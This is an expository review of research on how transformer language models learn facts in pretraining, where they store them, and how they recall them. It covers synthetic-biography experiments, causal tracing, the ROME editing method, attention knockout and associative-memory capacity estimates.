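# How language models acquire and store facts during pretraining

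## Facts, transformers and pretraining: the background

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text from what precedes it, using a very large collection of documents, much of it from the web. This stage is called pretraining. A pretrained model will normally continue "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa", although nobody gave it a table of countries and capitals. Researchers study where in the network such facts are stored, how training puts them there, and why the model can produce some of them when prompted but not others.

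Studies usually represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). Some papers call the attribute the object or the answer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) turns a triple into a test by writing out the subject and relation and leaving the model to supply the attribute. In ordinary prose, a relation can be compound or depend on its context, so a triple doesn't always fit. For that reason, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which takes its facts from Wikipedia articles, treats a fact as a proposition that links two entities. Most experiments on the network's internals use triples because researchers can generate and score them by the thousand.

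### From a prompt to a probability

Nearly all of this work concerns decoder-only transformers, the architecture of the GPT models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this architecture as a series of additions to a running vector, which is a useful description for asking where a fact enters that vector.

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2). Suppose that "The capital of Canada is" makes five tokens, one per word. A lookup table called the embedding matrix replaces each token with a vector of numbers. From then on every position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer of the network reads that vector and adds to it twice. In symbols, for position i and layer l:

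xᵢˡ = xᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + mᵢˡ

Here x is the residual stream, a is the output of the layer's attention heads, and m is the output of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP). One of the two models that Geva and colleagues analyzed repeats this step 48 times, and the other repeats it 28 times.

An attention head copies information between positions. It computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, then adds up their vectors in proportion to those weights. It multiplies the sum by its own matrix and writes the result into the current position's stream. Later tokens contribute nothing because they do not exist yet at the moment of prediction. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a first matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Many researchers interpret the two matrices as a key-value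 memory, in which the first detects patterns and the second writes the associated content.

This division of labour constrains how the model can arrive at "Ottawa". The model makes its prediction from the vector at the last token, "is", but the country's name is one position earlier. As Geva and colleagues stress, only attention moves information between positions, so some attention head must carry information about Canada to the last position. That information could be the identity of the country or the name of its capital, already looked up.

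After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Because the final vector is a sum, the score for "Ottawa" is also a sum, with one term from each attention head and each MLP layer (if we treat the rescaling steps between layers as fixed). Researchers use these terms to estimate how much each component contributed to an answer. An attribute may take several tokens, but the model predicts one at a time. Geva and colleagues count "Wash" as the attribute when the full answer is "Washington", so "correct" in experiments of this type often means that the first token is correct.

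### Learning by prediction

Pretraining text supplies its own answers: at every position, the next token in the document is the right one. The logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token is its log probability, and the same number with the sign reversed is the loss on that token. A token to which the model gave probability one half costs 1 bit, and a token at one in a hundred costs about 6.6 bits. The training loss is the average over all tokens. (Many papers use natural logarithms, in which case the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

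Training lowers this average by gradient descent, which computes the direction in which a small change to each weight in the network would reduce the loss, then moves all the weights slightly that way. Each update uses a set of text sequences called a batch. In the Pythia models, built for research on training (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*), a batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and a full run of about 300 billion tokens takes 143,000 updates. The learning rate scales the size of each update, and the learning-rate schedule sets how that rate changes over the run, typically with a short rise at the start and a decline towards the end. The same text therefore tends to move the weights less late in a run, which complicates comparisons between early and late training. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during the run.

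Nothing in this procedure refers to facts. In the sentence "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", grammar and common phrasing largely predict "of" and "is", but predicting "Ottawa" requires knowledge of Canada. If gradient descent stores the fact, it does so because storing it makes "Ottawa" more probable. The fact competes for the same weights with every other regularity in the corpus, most of which occur far more often.

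The average loss is therefore insensitive to rare facts, and a smooth, falling loss curve is poor evidence of what a model has learned about seldom-mentioned people and places. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained two versions of the same small transformer on invented biographies, one with 16-bit numbers in its matrix multiplications and one with 4-bit numbers. The final losses differed by about half a percent, yet the 4-bit version needed 1.32 times as many exposures (appearances of a fact in the training data) to reach the same recall. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Lu and Zhang divided their people into nine equal groups, which the model saw 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times, so the most frequent group supplied half of all the attribute words. The sentence frames that every biography shares dilute the rare facts further. The models had at most about 100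 million parameters (the adjustable weights of a network), but the arithmetic does not depend on model size.

### Reciting, storing and answering

A model trained on the sentence "Abraham Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, K.Y." may complete it from its opening words but still fail to answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?", as *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) points out. Reproducing a fact only in the wording of the training text is memorization, while a fact that the model can also give in answer to a question, or in new wording, is extractable knowledge. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and reserves the word "knowledge" for information that the model has abstracted from the form in which it appeared in training.

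A model that recites the Lincoln sentence must store the birthplace in its weights in some form, unless the opening words made it easy to guess. A model that answers the question wrongly may still have the birthplace stored. Researchers have tried to detect stored facts by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal vectors. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites several studies in which probes picked out the correct answer while the model's output was wrong.

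In its survey of earlier work, *On the Tip of the Tongue* also describes correct answers that a model scores above the wrong alternatives but never produces, even over many attempts.

The weights of commercial models are not public, so Calderon and colleagues test storage through the models' answers. They count a fact as encoded if the model, given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, supplies the fact in more than half of its gradable attempts. They count a fact as known only if the model passes four questions, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse (such as "Which country has Ottawa as its capital?"). They found that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested, but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. The definitions account for some of that gap, because one success is enough for a fact to count as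 encoded, while failing any of the four questions means it doesn't count as known. Even so, a wrong answer from such a model is weak evidence that it never acquired the fact.

Correct answers are also ambiguous, because a model trained on the web may answer the Lincoln question by drawing on a biography or because its training data included the question and its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that filtering out the question would not remove this ambiguity, since near-copies, translations and ungrammatical versions would remain. They therefore used invented people in their training data.

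### Synthetic biographies

One of their 100,000 invented people is Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, New Jersey. She studied Communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and works for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park, California. A program drew her attributes at random from fixed lists and described them in six sentences, each based on one of about 50 templates. She "originated from" Princeton in one version and "spent her early years" there in another. A model trained from scratch on such texts has no other source of information about her.

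This design limits what the model can infer. If the program draws each attribute independently, no fact about a person follows from any other, so a correct prediction has to come from memory. Allen-Zhu and Li's version has one exception, since the employer determines the city of work, but Zucchet and colleagues removed it by drawing the city at random. The experimenter also sets the exact number of exposures and can hold back some wordings for testing. Zucchet and colleagues wrote 25 templates for each attribute and split them separately for each person, with 20 for training and 5 for testing. The model may have read a test template in other people's biographies, but never with this person's name, so it cannot answer by reciting a remembered sentence.

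The biographies are less realistic than ordinary text because every person has the same six attributes and the templates cover a tiny part of the ways people write about one another. Zucchet and colleagues justify applying their findings to large models by citing earlier analyses that found similar storage and recall in small and large models. Those analyses are a reason to expect similar mechanisms, but a weaker reason to expect the same timing or the same number of exposures. Lu and Zhang also use a somewhat more realistic setup, inserting biographies of 20,000 people into ordinary web text, where they make up 7.2% of the tokens.

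Zucchet and colleagues also arranged every sentence so that the name and the type of attribute come before the value. Predicting the value therefore tests recall, without the model first having to be trained to answer questions. Their main measure is the attribute loss, which is the loss summed over all tokens of an attribute's value, then averaged over the six attributes and over the biographies in the batch. Summing over tokens, instead of averaging, keeps the measure comparable between a university whose name takes one token and one whose name takes six.

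The number to compare it with is the no-knowledge baseline, the lowest loss open to a model that has learned how attributes are distributed in the population and nothing about individuals. It equals the entropy of that distribution. With 200 equally likely universities, the best such a model can do is to give each a probability of 1/200, at a cost of log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The lists that Zucchet and colleagues used give these baselines:

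| Attribute | Possible values | Baseline in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | about 74,400 | 16.2 |
| Birthplace | 800 | 9.6 |
| Current city | 800 | 9.6 |
| Employer | 500 | 9.0 |
| University | 200 | 7.6 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Average | | 9.8 |

An average loss below 9.8 bits on held-out wordings means that the model has stored something about particular people. If it had narrowed Anya's university to ten equally likely candidates, the loss on that attribute would be log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, and information in the weights would account for the other 4.3 bits. A model that has stored some facts can still have a loss at or above the 9.8-bit baseline if it makes confident mistakes about the rest, because the logarithm penalises such mistakes heavily. Zucchet and colleagues therefore also report attribute accuracy, the share of attribute values for which the model predicts every token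 correctly.

### Evidence from real pretraining runs

Researchers rely on two sources of evidence about models trained on real text, the first of which is public checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the exact order of the training data. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a larger and more recent series. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published all intermediate checkpoints and the data for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Checkpoints show when a fact or a component appears in a real run, but they cannot isolate the effect of a single exposure. For most of a Pythia run, neighbouring checkpoints are 1,000 updates and 2.1 billion tokens apart, and studies often sample at wider intervals. *What do Language Models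 Learn and When?* (2026), for example, uses about twenty checkpoints per model.

The other source is injection. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of OLMo models from saved checkpoints, with the original data and optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps between updates). They inserted passages about fictional things, such as a "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars, into some batches. After every update, they measured the log probability of a target phrase from the passage, both in its original sentence and in paraphrases. Injection shows how an exposure at a known step affects a real model, but not how the model would learn and retain a real fact, which has related facts, and sometimes outdated or contradictory versions, elsewhere in the corpus. Chang and colleagues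 note the same limitation for the forgetting thresholds they estimate from these experiments.

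## How a trained model recalls a fact

When a trained model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the answer has to come from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks, have assembled an account of the steps between the prompt and the answer.

The first steps take place at the last token of the name. "Jordan" on its own could mean a country, a river or many different people, so attention heads in the early layers copy information about "Michael" into the residual stream at "Jordan". MLP layers at that position then detect the combination and add vectors for things associated with it, such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls, which researchers call subject enrichment. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes both operations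 in an idealised version of this example. Later tokens cannot affect what happens at "Jordan", so the MLP layers there add many attributes, regardless of which one the rest of the prompt is about.

The remaining steps take place at the last token of the prompt, "of", where the model makes its prediction. Some attention heads bring information about the relation ("plays the sport") to this position. In the middle and upper layers, attribute-extraction heads read from the enriched vector at "Jordan" and write the requested attribute into the stream at "of".

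Most of the evidence for this account comes from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, which are openly available models. The main experiments used versions with between 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. Later work on other models supports some parts of the account better than others.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

The idea that an MLP layer can look something up rests on a way of rewriting its computation. If we leave out the bias terms, the layer's output is a sum over its neurons:

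MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the layer's input vector, kᵢ is the i-th column of the first weight matrix (the key), and vᵢ is the i-th row of the second (the value). The product x · kᵢ measures how well the input matches the key, and f is the layer's non-linearity, such as a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a layer had three neurons and f(x · kᵢ) came to 0.2, 0 and 1.5, its output would be 0.2v₁ + 1.5v₃. A neuron whose key matched "Michael" together with "Jordan", and whose value pointed towards "basketball", would store Jordan's sport.

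This algebra holds for any MLP layer, including an untrained one. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what the keys and values of a trained model contain. They used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer, and drew ten neurons at random from every layer, 160 in total. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that best matched its key, and asked graduate students to look for patterns shared by at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". Topics such as television shows were more common from layer 10 upwards. Only one person judged each key, so the exact counts depend on individual judgement.

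The evidence about values is weaker. Geva, Schuster and colleagues used the unembedding matrix to convert each value vector into a ranking of the vocabulary, then checked whether the top-ranked token was the one that followed the key's best-matching text. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5%, which is still low but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guesses. The test may be too strict for the lower layers, whose value vectors could be in a format that the unembedding matrix can't decode.

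A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it, so the output is usually a blend of hundreds of values. A pattern such as "television shows" is also much broader than a fact about one person. The study made the key-value reading plausible, but it did not show that an MLP layer supplies the answer to a factual prompt. Showing that requires intervening in the network.

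### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced an intervention called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

In the clean run, the researchers record every internal vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, about three times as large as the normal spread of embeddings, so that the model loses track of what the prompt is about. The third run repeats the corrupted one with a single change: at one position and one layer, the researchers put back the vector from the clean run. The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it recovers:

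indirect effect = P(Seattle, corrupted with one vector restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Meng and colleagues averaged this quantity over 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. The large effect at this early site was a new finding. Vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to compute its prediction from them.

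They then restored the contributions of MLP and attention layers separately. At the subject's last token, MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and attention contributions only 1.6. Next, they restored a vector while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead produced no such difference between layers. This suggests that a low-layer vector identifies the Space Needle, and that the MLP layers above it have to run before the vector also carries "Seattle".

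Meng and colleagues went on to change facts by editing the weights. They treated the second matrix of one MLP layer, W, as an associative memory, meaning a matrix that returns a stored vector v when it multiplies a matching vector k. In this version the key is the whole pattern of neuron activations for a subject, instead of the weights of a single neuron. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), inserts a new pair (k\*, v\*) in one step:

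Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, for instance, the researchers average the activations at the end of its name over many short texts, which gives k\*. They then search for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C summarises which activation patterns are common in ordinary text, and the edit uses its inverse to reduce the effect on those patterns and so limit the damage to other memories.

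Meng and colleagues edited one MLP matrix in GPT-2 and raised the rate at which it gave the target answer from 22.2% to 99.8%, measured on 10,000 records from a standard question-answering benchmark. Such an edit can therefore install a fact. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6% on the same measure, and neither result shows that the original fact was stored in the edited layer. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold a given fact equally well.

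### From the subject to the last position

Causal tracing locates vectors that carry enough information to restore an answer, but it doesn't follow that information to the end of the prompt. In 2023, Geva and colleagues did so with attention knockout, which blocks the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions over a window of layers (nine at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J). They applied it to about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model had completed correctly.

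Blocking the last position from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the critical information about the subject does, and this order held whether the prompt named the subject first or second. The percentages measure only the importance of the direct connection, because information can still pass through other positions before the blocked window of layers.

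To see what the subject's vector contains by then, Geva and colleagues converted it into a ranking of the vocabulary and took the top 50 tokens. For Joe Montana, an American football player, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". They defined the attributes rate as the share of these tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. This rate rose through the layers to nearly 50% at the subject's last token. In GPT-2, the average of the name's raw token embeddings scored 4.1%, so most of the associated words were not present in the embeddings.

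MLP layers did most of the enrichment. Removing the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers at the subject's last token cut the attributes rate by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. This result places much of the processing in earlier layers than causal tracing had. The attributes rate is a rough measure, because a word can occur near a subject without being one of its attributes. For example, GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contained "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Jakarta".

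In the last step, extraction, Geva and colleagues counted an event whenever the token that an attention layer promoted most at the last position was the model's final answer. In GPT-2, this happened in at least one attention layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers at the same position. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's vector promoted, so the heads were not simply copying its strongest content. Enrichment still mattered, because extraction became up to 50% less frequent when the researchers gave the attention layers an early, less enriched version of the subject's vector.

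Some of these heads appear to store facts as well as move them. The matrix that a head applies to what it reads can map a subject directly to an attribute. Geva and colleagues calculated which tokens each head would promote most if it read the raw embedding of a token from the subject's name. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the answer among its top ten tokens. In GPT-2 the mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and some heads contained hundreds of them. The calculation is approximate because heads in a real run read enriched vectors instead of raw embeddings, but it casts doubt on the view that MLP layers store facts and attention only moves them.

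### The attempt to explain the lookup neuron by neuron

None of these experiments explains how a particular set of neurons turns "Michael Jordan" into "basketball". In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to find out. They focused on one task, recalling which sport an athlete plays, and worked out the overall circuit before studying the neurons.

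Researchers isolated five MLP layers from a pretrained language model and found that these layers could look up an athlete's sport on their own. Given a combined representation of the athlete's name, the layers identified the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes. Because the researchers had not trained the layers for this task, the result is good evidence that MLP layers in language models perform this kind of lookup.

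Nanda and colleagues ruled out some simple hypotheses about how the lookup works, but judged that they had mostly failed in their main aim of reverse-engineering it. A likely obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents far more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons that also help represent other features. As Beckmann points out, superposition is compatible with stored associations. A weight matrix can map the direction that represents "Michael Jordan" to the direction that represents "basketball" even if neither lines up with a neuron. There may therefore be no single neuron that stores Jordan's sport.

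### How the contributions add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that much of the selection of an attribute happens when the model adds up contributions that are individually unreliable. This is simpler than the query suggested by the description so far, in which the last position receives the relation and uses it to pick one attribute from the subject.

They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b and measured how much each attention head and MLP layer at the last position directly raised or lowered the score of each possible answer. They also separated the part of each head's output that came from the subject's tokens from the part that came from the relation's. They classed a head as a subject head if the subject's part contributed more than ten times as much to the correct answer as the relation's part, averaged over prompts with the same relation, and as a relation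 head if the reverse was true. They classed the rest as mixed heads.

Subject heads promote attributes of the subject, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. For example, one raised the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads promote many answers of the right kind, such as a range of cities after "has the capital city", with nearly the same strength for every country. Interventions on the strongest relation heads indicated that their output didn't depend on the subject, although preliminary results suggest that this is less true in larger models. Mixed heads do both, and the information they extract from the subject favours the correct answer. The MLP layers at the last position resemble relation heads, in that they raise the scores of a whole category of answers without singling out the correct one.

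Some invented scores show how the sum can be right when most of its parts are wrong. Take the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and three candidate answers:

| Contribution from | basketball | Chicago | football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Mixed heads | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MLP layers at the last position | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
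| Total | 6.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The subject heads favour "Chicago", while the relation heads and the MLP layers favour "football". Only "basketball" gets substantial support from both the subject and the relation, and a softmax over these three candidates gives it a probability of about 90%. If we delete the mixed heads, the totals become 4.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and "basketball" is still the most likely answer, at 67%.

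Chughtai and colleagues suggest that training favours this arrangement because several shallow computations are easier to build than one long one. Promoting some wrong answers does little harm, because the softmax exponentiates the scores and the right answer needs only a modest lead. Their dataset was small and handwritten, and they counted the model as correct on a prompt if the answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens, although it usually came first.

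Their account is less at odds with the 2023 results of Geva and colleagues than it first appears. An extraction event depends on the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so a subject head and a relation head in the same layer could produce one together. The jump from about 1,000th place to first is also ambiguous, because a head that specialises in sports could lift "basketball" that far for any prompt about Jordan. The additive account does change the role of the relation, which can influence the answer without any single head combining it with the subject.

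### Which relations are easy to detect

If several heads contribute separately to the choice of answer, information about the relation should be spread across them. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) tested how well a linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of its inputs, can identify the relation from the outputs of individual heads. They used three LLaMA models and one Qwen model with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a sentence with two names blanked out and had it write the sentence in full. The probe took its input from the position just before the second name.

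The probes, trained on five examples of each of five possible relations, identified the correct relation in 90–91% of cases, against 20% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the probes could use only what the heads had taken from the last token of the subject. Much of the usable information therefore came from other positions, as one would expect if heads also take information from the words that express the relation.

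When the probe had to choose among 16 relations, its results varied widely between them. In the largest LLaMA model, its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 99% for the relation between a star and its constellation but 40% for "part of". Probes were less precise for relations with many possible attributes and for those whose two entities tend to be linked in other ways. They were more precise when a few heads supplied most of the signal. Popovič and Färber could not establish the cause. A broad relation may be harder for the model to recognise, or the vectors for several relations may overlap so that a linear probe can't separate them.

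The probe identifies the relation, not the attribute, and its success doesn't prove that the model uses the same signal. Other researchers had already found that a linear function approximates the step from subject to attribute well for some relations and badly for others. Both results are reasons not to generalise from capitals and sports, which are unusually regular relations.

### Does a fact have a location?

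*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared causal tracing results with editing success and found that where tracing locates a fact does not predict where editing works best. Edits to layers with little traced effect could also change the fact. ROME had seemed to confirm causal tracing, because tracing pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network and editing one of them worked. But a successful edit at a traced location doesn't show that edits work better where the traced effect is stronger, that the location is necessary, or that it is the best place to edit.

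A plausible explanation is that all layers add to the same residual stream, so an edit can succeed at any point before the extraction heads read it, if it adds a strong enough signal for the new attribute. The original fact can stay where it was. Chughtai and colleagues mention a similar suggestion, that ROME may simply introduce a "loud" fact. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, a teaching page from the group of one of ROME's creators, concludes more broadly from the dispute that several layers and many parameters help retrieve a fact, so an edit in one place may be incomplete or have unintended effects.

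More recent work also suggests that models can retrieve the same attribute by several routes. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) traces how individual facts enter the vectors at the subject's tokens and reports redundancy among the layers involved. Earlier studies found similar backups among attention heads, some of which become active only when a researcher disables the usual ones. Redundancy makes every knockout experiment harder to interpret, because if removing a component has little effect, the component may be irrelevant or another may have taken over.

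None of this refutes the tracing results. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token brings back much of the answer's probability, and restoring it at a low layer has this effect only if the MLP layers at that position run. But a causal trace shows how information flows through one run of the model, not which weights hold the fact.

### Other model families

Nearly all the early tracing work used GPT models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, testing each on 100 facts it completed correctly. The DeepSeek models were distilled versions of Qwen and LLaMA models, so they don't count as an independent family.

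In the GPT and LLaMA models that Choe and colleagues present as representative, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered much of the answer's probability, as it had in the original study. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models based on them, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, concentrated in a few layers. The researchers then repeated the severing test, in which they restore a vector but keep one component's output in its corrupted state. They applied it to the layers where the effects were most concentrated, and it gave a different result:

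| Model | Loss of effect with attention severed | Loss of effect with MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, the Qwen models depend on their MLP layers about as heavily as the others. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates the role of attention, because information can bypass a severed attention layer. They also removed the outputs of five consecutive layers at a time and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still close in meaning to words associated with the subject. Removing early attention substantially reduced this count in the Qwen models, and they conclude that these models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

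That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Early attention also gathers the tokens of the subject's name, which the MLP layers need to look up the right subject, so removing it would damage recall even if every attribute were stored in an MLP layer. A greater dependence on this gathering would fit both the knockout result and the heavy losses when the MLP layers are severed. Separating the two explanations would require testing whether the early attention weights themselves map subjects to attributes, as Geva and colleagues did for the upper heads of GPT-2.

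The differences don't neatly match model families either. Early attention also contributed strongly in GPT-2 Large, LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on it in the knockout test, and one of the distilled Qwen models gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues explored whether how a model splits names into tokens, or some architectural detail, could be responsible, but the cause remains unclear.

The broad division of work between two positions holds up in these tests. At the subject's last token, early and middle layers build up a vector that carries many attributes, and MLP layers are essential to this in every model family that Choe and colleagues tested. Attention in later layers then brings the relevant part to the end of the prompt, where contributions from the subject and the relation combine. The evidence doesn't support the idea that each fact is stored in a single layer or neuron, or that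 attention only moves information. The division into two positions is also a simplification, since some of the enrichment and extraction can happen at the relation's tokens when they come after the subject.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two sites in all the language models it covers: early layers at the subject's tokens, and middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt. In LLaVA-style vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a pretrained language model, only the later site was active. The language model had learned to look up facts from names in its early layers, but the combined system did not use that pathway when a picture replaced the name.

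## How weights store facts, and how many they can hold

Experiments on trained models show that MLP layers and some attention heads supply a subject's attributes, but researchers have not found one neuron per fact. A network can instead store facts by using a whole weight matrix as an associative memory, which is how ROME treats one MLP matrix. Each fact then changes every weight slightly, so each weight helps store many facts.

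### One matrix, many facts

Suppose each fact has a key vector k for the input (Canada and "capital", say) and a value vector v for the answer (Ottawa), both with d entries and length 1. The product vkᵀ is a d × d matrix, whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th entry of v times the b-th entry of k. To store n facts, we add up their matrices:

W = Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ

Multiplying W by the key of fact i gives

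Wkᵢ = vᵢ(kᵢ · kᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(kⱼ · kᵢ) = vᵢ + crosstalk

The first term is the stored value, because a vector of length 1 has a dot product of 1 with itself. The crosstalk is a mixture of all the other values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the one we presented.

If all the keys are at right angles to each other, the crosstalk is zero. But a d-dimensional space can contain only d such directions, so the matrix would hold d facts in d² weights. Random keys avoid this limit because we can draw as many as we like, but they produce some crosstalk. Two random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in size (1/√d).

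The memory can tolerate this noise because the model doesn't need vᵢ back exactly. It only has to give the right answer a higher score than any other candidate, where a candidate's score is the dot product of its vector with the output. The right answer scores about 1. The score of a wrong answer, m, is

vₘ · Wkᵢ = Σⱼ (vₘ · vⱼ)(kⱼ · kᵢ)

Nearly every term in this sum multiplies two numbers of size 1/√d, so it has size 1/d and a random sign. (The terms for j = i and j = m are larger, about 1/√d, but still small.) The n terms partly cancel, which leaves a standard deviation of about √n/d. The largest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above zero. With d = 1,000, and therefore a million weights, the figures are:

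| Facts stored | Standard deviation of a wrong answer's score | Largest wrong score | Typical correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 1.5 | 1 |

The matrix can thus hold 10,000 facts, ten times its number of dimensions, with the right answer scoring well above the wrong ones. With 40,000 facts, the right answer still scores highest for a typical fact, but its score also varies by about 0.2 from fact to fact, so many facts are recalled wrongly. With 100,000, some wrong answer usually scores highest. This estimate follows *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which traces the construction to work from 1972.

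Even when recall succeeds, most of the output is crosstalk from other facts. With 10,000 facts, the crosstalk vector is about 3.2 units long (√(n/d)), compared with 1 for the stored value. Recall still works because the crosstalk is spread over a thousand dimensions, so only a small part of it points towards any one wrong answer. Each new fact adds a little more crosstalk to all the old ones, which is one way learning can damage what a model already knows.

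### Capacity in proportion to the number of weights

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved estimates of this type in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. If the keys and values are random and d² is larger than n times a power of log n, the sum of products retrieves all n facts with high probability. A matrix has d² weights, so its capacity is proportional to its number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

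The linear theorem requires every key to have its own answer, but real facts often share answers. For example, many people attended the same university. If c keys share the answer "Paris", their crosstalk all points toward "Paris", and the score of "Paris" for an unrelated key has a standard deviation of about √(c/d). With d = 1,000 and c = 1,000, that standard deviation is as large as a correct score. Nichani and colleagues note that when keys share answers, the capacity of a linear memory can be as low as d.

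An MLP layer can store more facts by adding neurons, without a larger d. Nichani and colleagues proved that a layer with m neurons, and so 2md weights, can store n facts if md is larger than n times a power of log n. Their construction leaves the first matrix random and uses the second to store the facts. The non-linearity lets the layer multiply each stored value by a power of the similarity between keys, instead of the similarity itself. This reduces crosstalk, because squaring a similarity of 0.03 reduces it to about 0.001, while an exact match stays at 1. The layer needs enough neurons to approximate the power accurately. When the researchers trained linear and MLP memories of different sizes, the number of facts that each could recall with 99% accuracy grew as the theorems predict.

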